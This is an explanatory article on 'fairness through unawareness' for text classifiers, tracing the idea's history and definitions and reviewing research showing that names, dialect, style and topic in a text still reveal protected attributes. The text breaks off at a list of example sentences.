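# Fairness Through Unawareness for Text Classifiers

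## What fairness through unawareness means and where it came from

Under fairness through unawareness, a computer system that makes or helps to make decisions is fair as long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes. These are personal characteristics, such as race, sex or religion, on which law or policy forbids discrimination. Some writers call this standard "blindness". A bank that adopts it deletes the columns for race and sex from its records before building a model of who repays loans, so the model uses only the remaining columns, such as income, debts and address.

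Fairness through unawareness is appealing because someone who never looks at race seems unable to discriminate by race, and anyone can check whether race is in the list of columns. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) describes it as the simplest definition of fairness and extremely easy to guarantee. But computer scientists mostly mention it to dismiss it, usually because one of the remaining columns, such as address, can act as a proxy. A proxy is a feature that is not itself a protected attribute but carries information about one.

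Most of that argument concerns tabular data. Text is harder to handle because the information about race or sex is in the words, rather than in a column that someone could delete.

### How a text classifier works

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, called labels. A newspaper might use one to mark readers' comments as toxic or acceptable, and an employer might use one to pick people to interview based on their résumés. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (a rare word such as "unawareness" may become "un", "aware" and "ness"). It then converts the tokens into numbers, computes a score from them, and outputs one of two labels depending on whether the score passes a threshold.

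Developers create the scoring rule from training examples, which are texts that already have labels. They run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. In the simplest kind of classifier, each word gets one weight, and a text's score is the sum of its words' weights. If most comments containing "idiot" are labeled toxic, "idiot" gets a high weight. So does any other word that appears more often in toxic comments than elsewhere, whatever the reason, and that can include the name of a group that commenters often abuse.

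Since about 2018 developers have mostly started from a pretrained model instead of from nothing. The standard example is BERT, which Google released that year. Google's researchers trained it on books and Wikipedia, largely by hiding words and having the model guess them. A developer who wants a toxicity filter adds a small output layer to BERT and trains the whole thing further on labelled comments, a step that goes by the name of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needs far fewer labelled examples than training from nothing. But the numbers that BERT computes for a word depend on the sentence around it, so there is no single weight for "woman" that an auditor could look up or set to zero. The model also brings along associations between words from a great deal of text that nobody labelled or checked for this purpose. (Large language models can now classify from a written instruction, with no fine-tuning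 at all.)

### The formal definition

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) give the definition that many later papers repeat. They write A for a person's protected attributes, X for the other observable features, Y for the outcome to predict, and Ŷ ("Y-hat") for the prediction. They take the choice of attributes in A as given. An algorithm is fair through unawareness as long as its decision process does not explicitly use A, so any model of the form Ŷ = f(X) qualifies, but one of the form Ŷ = f(X, A) does not.

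That condition restricts only the rule's inputs, so it puts no limit on who gets the loans. A lender could meet it and still turn down every applicant from one ethnic group, provided the rule used postcodes to do so.

An outsider can't tell from results alone whether a system meets the standard of fairness through unawareness. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that Google's advertising system showed listings for high-income jobs to men at nearly six times the rate for women. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare offers this finding as a possible case of fairness through unawareness. It may be one, but the ratio would look the same whether the system read a gender field or picked up gender from browsing habits, and only the first would break the rule.

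Kusner and colleagues (2017) restrict only the decision process, while *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) extends the ban to training, so that protected attributes may not explicitly influence how developers build the model. Suppose a developer uses people's recorded sex during training to find and shrink a gap between men and women, then ships a model that never receives sex as an input. The 2017 wording permits this, but the 2025 wording seems to forbid it. The statistician Sharad Goel describes a still broader version, called anti-classification, in the abstract for one of the talks announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*. His version rules out proxies as well as the attributes themselves.

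Applied literally, the definition of Kusner and colleagues places almost no constraint on a text classifier. If the classifier's only input is the comment X, it does not receive A as a separate input, so it meets the definition even if it has learned to penalize the word "Muslim" heavily. Anyone who wants the definition to constrain text classifiers must first decide which parts of X count as A.

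The main alternatives to unawareness test a model's predictions instead of its inputs. Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable predictions in each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Equality of opportunity requires the same rate among people whose true outcome is favourable: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the second criterion and calls such criteria "oblivious" because testing them requires only the predictions, true outcomes and group memberships. Checking unawareness instead requires knowing what goes into the model, but not anyone's group membership.

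### Redundant encoding

The standing objection to unawareness is redundant encoding, which means that the remaining data still contain enough information to recover the protected attribute after its own field is deleted. Suppose that some function g recovers the attribute exactly, so that A = g(X). Then any model f(X, A) that uses the attribute openly is equal to f(X, g(X)), which is a function of X alone. This rewritten model meets the definition of unawareness, but it makes the same decision about every person as the original model, which violates it.

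A single feature rarely comes close to revealing a sensitive attribute exactly. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, uses the example of visits to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is nearly useless for guessing someone's sex, but a whole browsing history contains many such features, which can be combined to make a better guess.

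An idealised case illustrates how quickly group membership becomes predictable as features are added. Suppose two groups are the same size and have n features that vary independently within each group. Each feature follows a normal distribution, and the two groups' averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The best possible guess of group membership is then right with probability Φ(0.1 × √n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 54 per cent with one feature, 84 per cent with a hundred and about 98 per cent with four hundred. Real features carry overlapping information, so accuracy rises more slowly in practice, but it still rises. A text classifier that gives every word in its vocabulary a weight has tens of thousands of features.

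A classifier can exploit this without anyone intending it to. If the protected attribute correlates with the labels, a combination of other features that tracks the attribute will improve accuracy, so training tends to put weight on it. The textbook gives the invented example of a company that predicts income from DNA. DNA reveals ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in some countries, so the model ends up sorting people by ancestry. Deleting a few genetic markers would not help, because the information is spread over the whole genome.

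The argument does depend on how rich the data are. According to the textbook, a small set of features that researchers chose by hand to be roughly independent of one another may contain no good substitute for the attribute. If a model uses six such features plus the attribute, deleting the attribute can therefore remove information. It is hard to think of a text with so few features and so little overlap between them.

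### From data mining to "blindness"

Researchers made essentially this objection before the field had a name for fairness through unawareness. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, studied classification rules like those a program extracts from past credit decisions, such as "applicants from this district with no savings: refuse". They showed that removing all the discriminatory attributes, which they called a naive approach, is not enough when other background knowledge is available. They tied the problem to redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there, and tested their method on a German credit dataset.

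Background knowledge here means facts from outside the dataset. The same three researchers' longer article, *Data mining for discrimination discovery* (2010), gives census data as an example. It distinguishes direct discrimination, which an analyst can find by inspecting the rules, from indirect discrimination, which an analyst can find only by combining the rules with background knowledge.

A made-up example shows how the combination works. Suppose a bank's rule leads it to refuse 90 per cent of applicants from one district, where, according to the census, 80 per cent of applicants belong to a minority. Even if the bank refused every non-minority applicant there, 70 of every 100 applicants would still be minority applicants it refused. The bank therefore refuses at least 70 of every 80 minority applicants in the district, or 87.5 per cent. If it refuses 30 per cent of applicants across the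 city, the district rule works as a rule about the minority, even though it never mentions them.

The computer science literature seems to have first called this standard "fairness through blindness". The name appears in an appendix to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), under the heading "Catalog of Evils", which lists the forms of discrimination that the paper's method was meant to prevent. The first is blatant explicit discrimination, where a system tests for membership in a group and treats its members worse. The second is discrimination through redundant encoding, where the system replaces the explicit test with one that is equivalent in practice. Dwork and colleagues describe this as a successful attack on fairness through blindness, which they briefly explain as simply ignoring attributes such as sex or race, without crediting the idea to anyone.

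They argue that deleting a Facebook user's entries for sex and for "interested in men/women" almost surely does not hide homosexuality. They cite an informal 2009 study, "Gaydar", which found a threshold for predicting whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends. Months or years of online activity may have group membership "embedded holographically" in them, and they add that such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody recognises it. Listing the proxies and deleting those as well would therefore not solve the problem.

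"Fairness Through Awareness" instead proposed treating similar people similarly. Someone, perhaps a regulator, defines a distance d(x, y) that measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and the system must give people a short distance apart nearly the same chances of each outcome. The "awareness" in the title refers to this measure. Building it requires knowledge of the task and of the groups involved, and the paper acknowledges that obtaining it is among the hardest parts of the scheme.

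### How blindness became unawareness

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the 2011 paper with four others, kept using the older word, "blindness", for some years. His undated slides for a talk, *Fairness through Awareness*, list a 2013 paper as recent work and present "Fairness through Blindness" as a first attempt, with the motto "We don't even look at 'race'!" The next slide shows why this fails, with the example that a visitor to artofmanliness.com has a 90 per cent chance of being male. Hardt's 2014 essay *How big data is unfair* makes the same case without using either name, and notes that race and gender are typically "redundantly encoded" in any sufficiently rich set of features.

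Hardt switched from "fairness through blindness" to "fairness through unawareness" in the autumn of 2016. On 6 September, Hardt wrote in a personal blog post, *approaching fairness* (2016), that "fairness through blindness" fails because redundant encodings exist. Hardt's 7 October post on the Google research blog, *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning* (2016), used almost the same sentence, with "unawareness" in place of "blindness". That post advertised a paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro, dated 11 October, which calls ignoring protected attributes a naive approach and "fairness through unawareness" an ineffective idea. The paper cites the 2008 work of Pedreschi and colleagues for redundant encodings.

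The later papers discussed here cite no use of the new name before October 2016, though that is weak evidence that none exists. Both October texts put the phrase in quotation marks, perhaps because it was already in use in talks and conversation, or perhaps only to mark a play on the title of the 2011 paper. If it is a play on that title, the fit is loose, because Dwork and colleagues used "awareness" to mean knowledge of which people are alike for a given task, which is much more than a column for race.

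Later writers have blurred this history a little. For instance, *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) credits Dwork and colleagues with the result that "fairness through unawareness" does not work. They did establish that result, but the phrase the paper puts in quotation marks is newer and isn't theirs.

### The paper that often gets the credit

A more misleading misattribution appears in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), which credits Grgić-Hlača and colleagues with first proposing fairness through unawareness as a baseline and dates the proposal to 2018. This merges two claims that Kusner and colleagues make when they introduce the approach. They say that it was initially proposed as a baseline, without saying by whom, and that it has recently found favour with more general approaches, citing *The Case for Process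 Fairness in Learning* (2016) by Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues as an example. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) cites the 2016 paper for arguments in favour of unawareness in certain scenarios.

The 2016 paper never uses the term "fairness through unawareness". It comes closest when it describes earlier work as aiming for high accuracy without using legally prohibited features. It then introduces a broader notion, which it calls process fairness. A classifier's process fairness is the share of a society's members who consider it fair to use every one of the classifier's features.

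Unawareness is what one would get in a special case. If everybody thought it unfair to use the protected attributes and fair to use everything else, a classifier would score 1 if it left them out and 0 if it did not. Real opinion is less tidy, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues set out to measure it. They recruited 100 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked about nine features that one might use to predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They asked whether each feature was fair to use, whether it was fair if it made the prediction more accurate, and whether it was fair if it made Black people more likely than white people to get a high-risk rating. Four of the nine features show the spread:

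| Feature | Fair to use | Fair if it raises accuracy | Fair if it raises racial disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

Race came last under all three questions, which gives some support to the intuition behind unawareness. But the share who accepted its use doubled, from 21 to 42 per cent, when respondents were asked to assume that it made the predictions more accurate, so for many of them the objection was not absolute. The sample was small and skewed, with 84 white and three Black respondents out of 100, and the question was about risk ratings for Black defendants.

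The researchers then measured how much accuracy classifiers lose when they are held to a high level of process fairness. They used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected to examine a commercial risk tool called COMPAS. They trained a classifier on each of the 512 subsets of nine features. The most accurate was right 68.1 per cent of the time. It used race, gender and age, and only 12 per cent of respondents thought all of its features were fair to use. Among classifiers with a process fairness above 0.9, all of which leave out race, gender and age, the best reached 64.5 per cent. A classifier with no features gets about 56 per cent, so the loss of 3.6 points is a bit under a third of the improvement that the most accurate classifier made over it.

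The 64.5 per cent figure must come from the more lenient count, which also includes people who accept a feature once it improves accuracy. On the plain question, only the number of prior offences won approval from more than 90 per cent of people, and a classifier that uses that feature alone reaches 63.0 per cent. The gap also doesn't measure the accuracy lost to unawareness alone, since a high score can also require dropping features that no law protects, such as juvenile offences.

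### Its standing since

By 2017, surveys usually listed the standard first and included a warning about it. In *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017) class it as a demand for equal treatment rather than equal results. They link it to race-blind policy in education, housing, credit and criminal justice, where they note that other scholars have documented discrimination under race-blind rules. They judge it unsuitable when both the protected attribute is easy to deduce from other data and credible surveys show that structural barriers exist, but they acknowledge that blind approaches have worked for some specific tasks. Kusner and colleagues are more critical, and give a hypothetical example about red cars and insurance in which leaving race out introduces unfairness.

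Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, accept that leaving out protected attributes cannot guarantee fairness, but they dispute that it must make predictions worse. Several models trained on the same data can be about equally accurate and still treat groups quite differently. In their experiments, the models without the protected attribute often had smaller gaps between groups at almost the same accuracy. They pay particular attention to logistic regression, the usual method for tabular data, in which including the attribute can make the gap in decisions larger than the gap in the underlying data. It is unclear whether anything similar holds for text, because "without the protected attribute" does not yet have a clear meaning there.

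People who work on language have often encountered the definition through a general survey, *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021) by Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues, which also reviews bias in language processing. Its wording is close to that of Kusner and colleagues and is still written for a table with a column to leave out. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* gives the example of an employer who might follow the standard by omitting explicit details such as gender or ethnicity from résumés. But a résumé is a text, and an employer who deletes the line "Sex: female" can still see the applicant's first name, women's college and netball captaincy, all of which can indicate her sex.

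## How a text reveals protected attributes

A text has no column for sex that a developer could delete, and the words that indicate sex usually convey other information too. "Netball captain" on a résumé is evidence of leadership, which an employer may properly consider, and also evidence that the applicant is a woman, so deleting the phrase removes both. Such words aren't labeled, so a developer who wants to remove them has to find them first, and there may be hundreds.

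### The subject and the author

A text can indicate the protected attributes of both the person it is about and the person who wrote it. "My Muslim neighbour plays the drums all night" gives the neighbour's religion but not the writer's. In "She at the library studying", the pronoun gives the subject's sex, while the missing "is" suggests that the writer may speak African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans use. The subject and author of a résumé are normally the same person, but someone else writes a letter of recommendation, and how that person writes about women may put an applicant at a disadvantage.

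*The Authors Matter* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) calls bias related to the people a text mentions "explicit" and bias related to the people who write it "implicit". The two need different checks. For explicit bias, an auditor can write a counterfactual text, a copy that changes only what the original says or shows about a mentioned person's protected attribute, and compare the classifier's outputs for the two. Ghimire (2025) did this in *How AI Fails* with toxic-bert, a free toxicity classifier fine-tuned from BERT. "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scored 0.68 out of 1 for toxicity, and the same sentence with "Muslim" in place of "Christian" scored 0.90. A website that removed everything scoring above 0.7 would remove only the second sentence.

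An author's group seldom depends on one word that an auditor could swap. The auditor needs texts from authors whose group is known, along with the correct label for each text, and can then compare error rates between groups. That takes more work, and it requires personal information that many websites don't have. (Rewriting the same text in another dialect is a cheaper substitute, but it only covers dialect.)

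### From identity terms to style

The most obvious signs of protected attributes in a text are identity terms, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "woman", which name a protected group or a member of it. They mostly describe the people a text is about. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested how commercial moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw (part of Google) respond to these terms, using more than five million queries in 2024. In one test, the researchers replaced the name of a majority group with that of a minority without changing the rest of the sentence. Most minority terms raised the hate speech score. On a scale from 0 to 1, "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. Terms for Latin American people usually lowered it slightly.

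The likely cause is that these words often appear in hateful posts in the training data. Hartmann and colleagues found that in HateXplain, a public collection of labelled posts, 85 per cent of the sentences containing their neutral minority terms were labelled hate speech. The companies disclose little about their own training data, but their services behave as if it were similar. In one dataset of 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400.

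Names and pronouns are almost as explicit as identity terms and far more common. An identity term appears only if someone brings the subject up, but it is hard to write three sentences about a person in English without using "he" or "she". A first name usually indicates sex and often suggests ethnicity, religion or age. Names and pronouns are also the easiest clues to remove, because a program can look them up in a list. Developers who want to blind a classifier to protected attributes therefore tend to start with scrubbing, which means deleting or masking names, pronouns and identity terms.

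Other words turn up mostly with members of a group without naming it. "Headscarf" suggests a Muslim woman, although other women wear headscarves too, as Queen Elizabeth II often did. "Women's chess club" is a borderline case, since it contains an identity term but describes a hobby. The phrase comes from the best-known example of the problem, a recruiting program that Amazon began building in 2014. Dastin (2018) described the program for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, after speaking to five people familiar with it. The program rated applicants from one to five stars, and it marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

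Amazon had trained the program on ten years of job applications, most of them from men. According to Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018), the company removed the negative weights on these words but couldn't rule out similar problems. Amazon dissolved the team in early 2017, partly because the program was not finding useful candidates. Reuters reported that recruiters had looked at the program's recommendations, but Amazon said they never used it to evaluate anyone.

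In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) generated 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies chosen to suggest one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. A Malay applicant might belong to a kompang (hand drum) ensemble, and a male applicant might build custom PCs. When the researchers asked language models to guess the applicants' groups, the F1 scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a classifier finds most of a group's members and wrongly includes few others. The models could identify ethnicity from languages alone and gender from hobbies and activities.

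Those scores are high partly because Tan and colleagues chose markers that people would recognise as stereotypes. *Beyond the Name* (2026) made the task harder by keeping the listed languages the same and varying how obvious the other cues were. The models still identified the intended ethnic group 75.7 per cent of the time. They were always right when the cues were most obvious, but when the cues were faintest the rate ranged from 8.6 to 69 per cent depending on the model, so whether a cue reveals someone's ethnicity depends on the model reading the text as well as the text itself.

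Dialect and grammar mostly reveal attributes of the author. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, illustrate African American English with two tweets. One omits the verb "is", with "he woke" for "he is woke". The other has "den" for "then" and "finna", short for "fixing to", for something about to happen. Other features of the dialect include "be" for habitual action, as in "I be out every Friday". These features don't prove an author's race, since not all African Americans speak the dialect and some people who do are not African American.

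Dialect can cause errors before a text reaches the classifier. Software that analyses English tweets often starts by discarding those in other languages, and langid.py, a popular language identifier, classed two English tweets written in dialect as Danish with more than 99.9 per cent confidence. Blodgett and O'Connor tested four such tools on 20,000 tweets, comparing tweets whose wording is typical of Black neighbourhoods with tweets typical of white ones. For tweets of up to five words, Twitter's own tool recognised 54.0 per cent of the first group as English and 73.7 per cent of the second. Anyone using it to sample opinion would therefore undercount the first group's short tweets by 27 per cent relative to the second's. For most longer tweets, the gap was only a few percentage points.

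The last carriers are topic and style, which no list of words will capture. Topic can reveal a protected attribute of the author or the person described. For example, a post about prostate trouble is probably by or about a man. Style is harder to describe, but Amazon's program seems to have picked it up. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which have nothing to do with sex but were more common on male engineers' résumés, according to NYSSCPA's *Amazon Discards Computer Program for Vetting Resumes* (2018), an accountants' society's summary of the Reuters report.

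It is difficult to separate the effects of topic and style. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tried to do so for individual authors by asking Opus 5.5, a language model, to name people behind 34 recent research papers. The model named one of a paper's authors 12 per cent of the time when given five keywords and asked who works on the topic, 53 per cent of the time when given the title and abstract, and more often still when given the full text. Some of that last increase presumably comes from style, though a full paper also contains more about its topic than an abstract does.

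Writing style seems to reveal an author's demographic group as well as their individual identity. Wyss (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, studied classifiers that pick the author of a post from a list of suspects. When Wyss removed the true author from the list, the classifiers tended to pick someone who shared that author's demographic characteristics. The audit covered gender, age and native language.

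### How weak cues add up

Scrubbing the obvious carriers is an incomplete remedy because faint cues in a text add up, just as the visits in a browsing history do. Suppose that a text is initially equally likely to come from group A or group B. It contains ten ordinary words, none of them an identity term, and each is 1.3 times as likely to appear in a text from group A as in one from group B.

By Bayes' rule, each word multiplies the odds by 1.3. After one word the odds are 1.3 to 1, which is a probability of 57 per cent, hardly better than a coin toss. After five words they are 3.7 to 1, or 79 per cent. After all ten they are

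1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8 to 1,

and the probability that the text comes from group A is 13.8/14.8, or about 93 per cent.

A classifier that adds up its words' weights can do this calculation without any special design, because adding the logarithms of odds is the same as multiplying the odds. If each of the ten words has a weight of about 0.26, the natural logarithm of 1.3, the total is about 2.6, which corresponds to odds of about 13.8 to 1.

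The calculation assumes that the words are independent within each group, so that finding one doesn't make the others more or less likely. In real text, related words tend to appear together. A résumé that contains "fixture" probably also contains "league" and "season", because all three come from the same paragraph about football. If the ten words formed five pairs that always appeared together, there would be only five independent cues, and the probability would be 79 per cent. If all ten always appeared together, it would be 57 per cent. A classifier that treated them as ten separate cues would output 93 per cent in either case, so it would be overconfident.

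Words can also reveal more together than they do separately. "He", "be" and "late" are common in any kind of English and indicate very little on their own, but "he be late" is a good sign of African American English. A classifier can use that combination only if it takes word order into account instead of just counting words.

Two other assumptions in the example make the writer's group easier to infer. First, all ten words point to the same group, whereas a real text contains cues in both directions. If seven words pointed to group A and three equally strong ones to group B, the three would cancel out three of the seven, and the remaining four would give a probability of 74 per cent. Second, the example starts from even odds. If only one writer in ten belonged to group A, the same ten words would raise the probability from 10 per cent to about 60.

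### What scrubbing leaves behind

The standard measurement of how much real texts reveal about protected attributes comes from *Bias in Bios*, by De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019). They collected 397,340 short English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by searching for lines that start with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept 28 occupations, ranging in size from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). Half of the biographies are no longer than 72 words. They took each person's gender from the pronouns, and the dataset records it only as male or female.

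The researchers removed the opening sentence, which gives the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict it from the rest. They used about 258,000 biographies for training and tested the classifiers on about 99,000 others. They compared three ways of turning a biography into numbers:

- A bag of words records which words appear and ignores their order.
- Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers learned from a large body of other text, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. A biography is then the average of its words.
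- A recurrent neural network reads the embeddings in order, forwards and backwards, and learns how much weight, or "attention", to give each word.

Each classifier was trained twice, once on the full text and once on a scrubbed version without the person's first name or the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms".

The measure of bias is the gap in true positive rates, which for each occupation is the share of women the classifier identifies correctly minus the share of men. Using a bag-of-words representation of the full text, the classifier identified 71 per cent of male surgeons but 54.5 per cent of female ones, a gap of 16.5 points. Women were 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test but 11.6 per cent of those the classifier identified correctly. A recruiter who used it to find surgeons would start from a pool with a smaller share of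 women than the profession has.

Surgeons were typical in this respect. Across the 28 occupations, the gap correlated strongly with the share of women in the occupation, so the classifiers usually did worse on whichever gender was in the minority. Scrubbing reduced this correlation but left most of it:

| Representation | Correlation, full text | Correlation, scrubbed text | Predictions that change when gender words are swapped |
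|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

The correlation describes the pattern of the gaps, not their size. The gaps also shrank after scrubbing, though they remained very large for some occupations. In this case, scrubbing made the classifiers fairer while overall accuracy stayed about the same, which counts against the view that blindness is always useless or harmful.

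The last column of the table comes from a test on the full-text classifiers, in which De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she", and counted how many predictions changed. Some of the changes match familiar stereotypes. Of the female rappers whom the bag-of-words classifier classified correctly only after the swap, 14.7 per cent had previously been classified as models.

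To find out how much gender information remained, the researchers trained new classifiers, which later researchers would call probes, to predict gender from the scrubbed biographies. They used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations so that the classifiers could not guess gender from the job. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5 per cent of the time and the recurrent network 68.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Both figures are well below the 93 per cent in the made-up example, but the biographies are short, and their cues overlap and conflict.

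The words that received the most attention in the network's gender predictions were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". De-Arteaga and colleagues then checked whether the occupation classifier used them too. After scrubbing, the classifier gave "women" more attention than before in every occupation, even those with little or no gap between men and women. This suggests that it was using the word as a proxy for the missing pronouns. A classifier can evidently use gender without treating men and women very differently, and comparing outcomes would miss this breach of unawareness.

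The researchers also gave the word "she" to the network trained on scrubbed biographies. The network assigned it high attention, even though the word never appeared in those biographies. The embeddings came from other text in which "she" was common, so the network already had information about how the word is used.

A longer list would have caught all five of the top proxies, so *Bias in Bios* doesn't show how much gender information would remain after a thorough scrub. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) used a much longer list in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*. They replaced names with placeholders in 8,992 letters for applicants to an anaesthesiology training programme in the United States. They then converted every male term to its female equivalent, including family words and terms such as "fraternity". Three language models fine-tuned on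 the edited letters predicted the applicant's gender with up to 68 per cent accuracy.

That figure is similar to the one for biographies, but it is slightly worse than always guessing "male" would achieve, because 69 per cent of the letters were about men. A fairer measure is the F1 score averaged over the two genders, which was about 57 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for always guessing "male" and about 48 per cent for tossing a coin. So the letters carried some information about gender, but not much. "Emotional" and "humanitarian" were among the words that pointed to a woman. The letter writers chose these words, so they may reflect what the applicants were like, or only how people describe women.

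*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender remained easy to recover from German résumés written by language models, even after the résumés were anonymised and gendered forms were replaced with neutral ones. The gender signal came mainly from a small and stable set of neutral-looking words, such as "ergebnisorientiert" (results-oriented). Ethnicity was only weakly recoverable. Because language models wrote these résumés, the result may reflect how the models write more than how German men and women describe themselves.

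### Classifiers that respond to the author

In the biographies and letters, the attribute belonged to the person described. Liu and colleagues studied classifiers whose output depends on who wrote the text. In their example, a Black author writes "Yup, I goin to be a great guest!" and the classifier labels this cheerful sentence negative. It correctly labels a white author's version, which differs only slightly, using "Yes" and "going", words that have no bearing on whether the author is happy.

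To show how this can happen, they used three sets of tweets with labels for the author's race, gender or age, and deliberately skewed the training data. In the first group, positive examples outnumbered negative ones by four to one, and in the second group the ratio was reversed. The training set as a whole had equal numbers of each label and of each group. A classifier that used only the relevant words should then perform about equally well for both groups. Theirs did not:

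| Task and author attribute (first group / second group) | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad tweet; race (white / Black) | 47.0% / 23.4% | 21.3% / 62.8% |
| Tweet mentions another user; gender (male / female) | 23.9% / 12.3% | 13.1% / 23.0% |
| Tweet mentions another user; age (18–34 / 35 and over) | 24.9% / 9.9% | 16.5% / 26.4% |

The classifier wrongly labelled 63 per cent of happy tweets by Black authors as sad, compared with 21 per cent of those by white authors. The writing itself was the only part of the input that indicated the author's race.

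Liu and colleagues also trained a second classifier to predict the author's group, and compared the words that most influenced each classifier. The more they skewed the training data, the more the two sets of words overlapped. With balanced data, the overlap and the difference in results between groups were both smaller. This supports their explanation that the classifier uses the author's style as a shortcut. But they introduced the skew themselves, and a ratio of four to one is large, so the table shows what can go wrong but not how often it does.

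*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in existing tools, using more than a million posts whose writers had labelled their own emotions. Such datasets often rely instead on a stranger's judgement of what the writer felt. The researchers preregistered their design. Across 414 combinations of classifier and emotion, error rates were consistently higher for posts by men. A developer who checked only whether the classifiers did worse on posts by women, as many people would expect, would have missed this.

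### Toxicity classifiers and African American English

Research on author-related bias has concentrated on toxicity filters, where an error can remove someone's post. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the early results, which date from 2019. Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found the same bias in all five.

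The labels are part of the cause. The review also covers research from 2022 in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would reproduce that judgement and look accurate when tested on more labels from the same people.

Ghimire's 2025 test of toxic-bert shows that the gap persists in at least one popular classifier. The test used 10,000 tweets that an earlier statistical model had matched to African American English and 10,000 matched to standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the first set and 0.148 for the second. For "identity hate", another of the classifier's categories, the averages were 0.046 and 0.005. The comparison doesn't isolate dialect, because the two sets contain different tweets and may differ in subject or profanity. Ghimire also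 assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. The classifier's developers now recommend a successor.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a study of emotion classifiers, deals better with that problem. It uses 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them with many features of African American English. Only Black annotators fluent in the dialect labelled the emotions in those tweets. Among the tweets that contained no anger, SpanEmo, a popular classifier built on BERT, wrongly detected it in 60 per cent of those with many dialect features and 25 per cent of the others.

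Swearing seems to account for part of this. The classifiers' outputs depended more on the dialect's profanity-based features than the Black annotators' judgements did. One such feature is "ass" as an intensifier, as in "some random-ass bar", which need not express anger. Annotators from outside the community were also more influenced by these features than those inside it. However, only three annotators were from the community, and the tweets date from 2010 to 2014. All 19 large language models tested in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) showed a similar bias, rating the same text as more toxic when it was in African American English.

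Dialect is probably not the largest source of wrongly removed posts. When Hartmann and colleagues examined 928 harmless texts that the commercial services had flagged as hate speech, they attributed 1 to 7 per cent to dialect, depending on the service. Neutral sentences containing an identity term made up 6 to 27 per cent. Those shares depend on the two datasets they used, neither of which was designed to sample dialects, so they could be quite different on a website with many Black users.

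## Deciding what the standard forbids in a text

A developer who wants a classifier to ignore protected attributes has to decide which words that rules out. "Gay" is an obvious candidate and "netball" a less obvious one, and the definition that Kusner and colleagues wrote with tables in mind doesn't settle either case. Researchers have proposed several ways to draw the line. Only one of the five below began as a restatement of fairness through unawareness for text, but a developer or auditor could adopt any of them. It helps to try each on the same few texts:

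- "Some people are gay."
- "That's so gay."
- "I like this city! There are many black people!"
- "I bought a new black desk."
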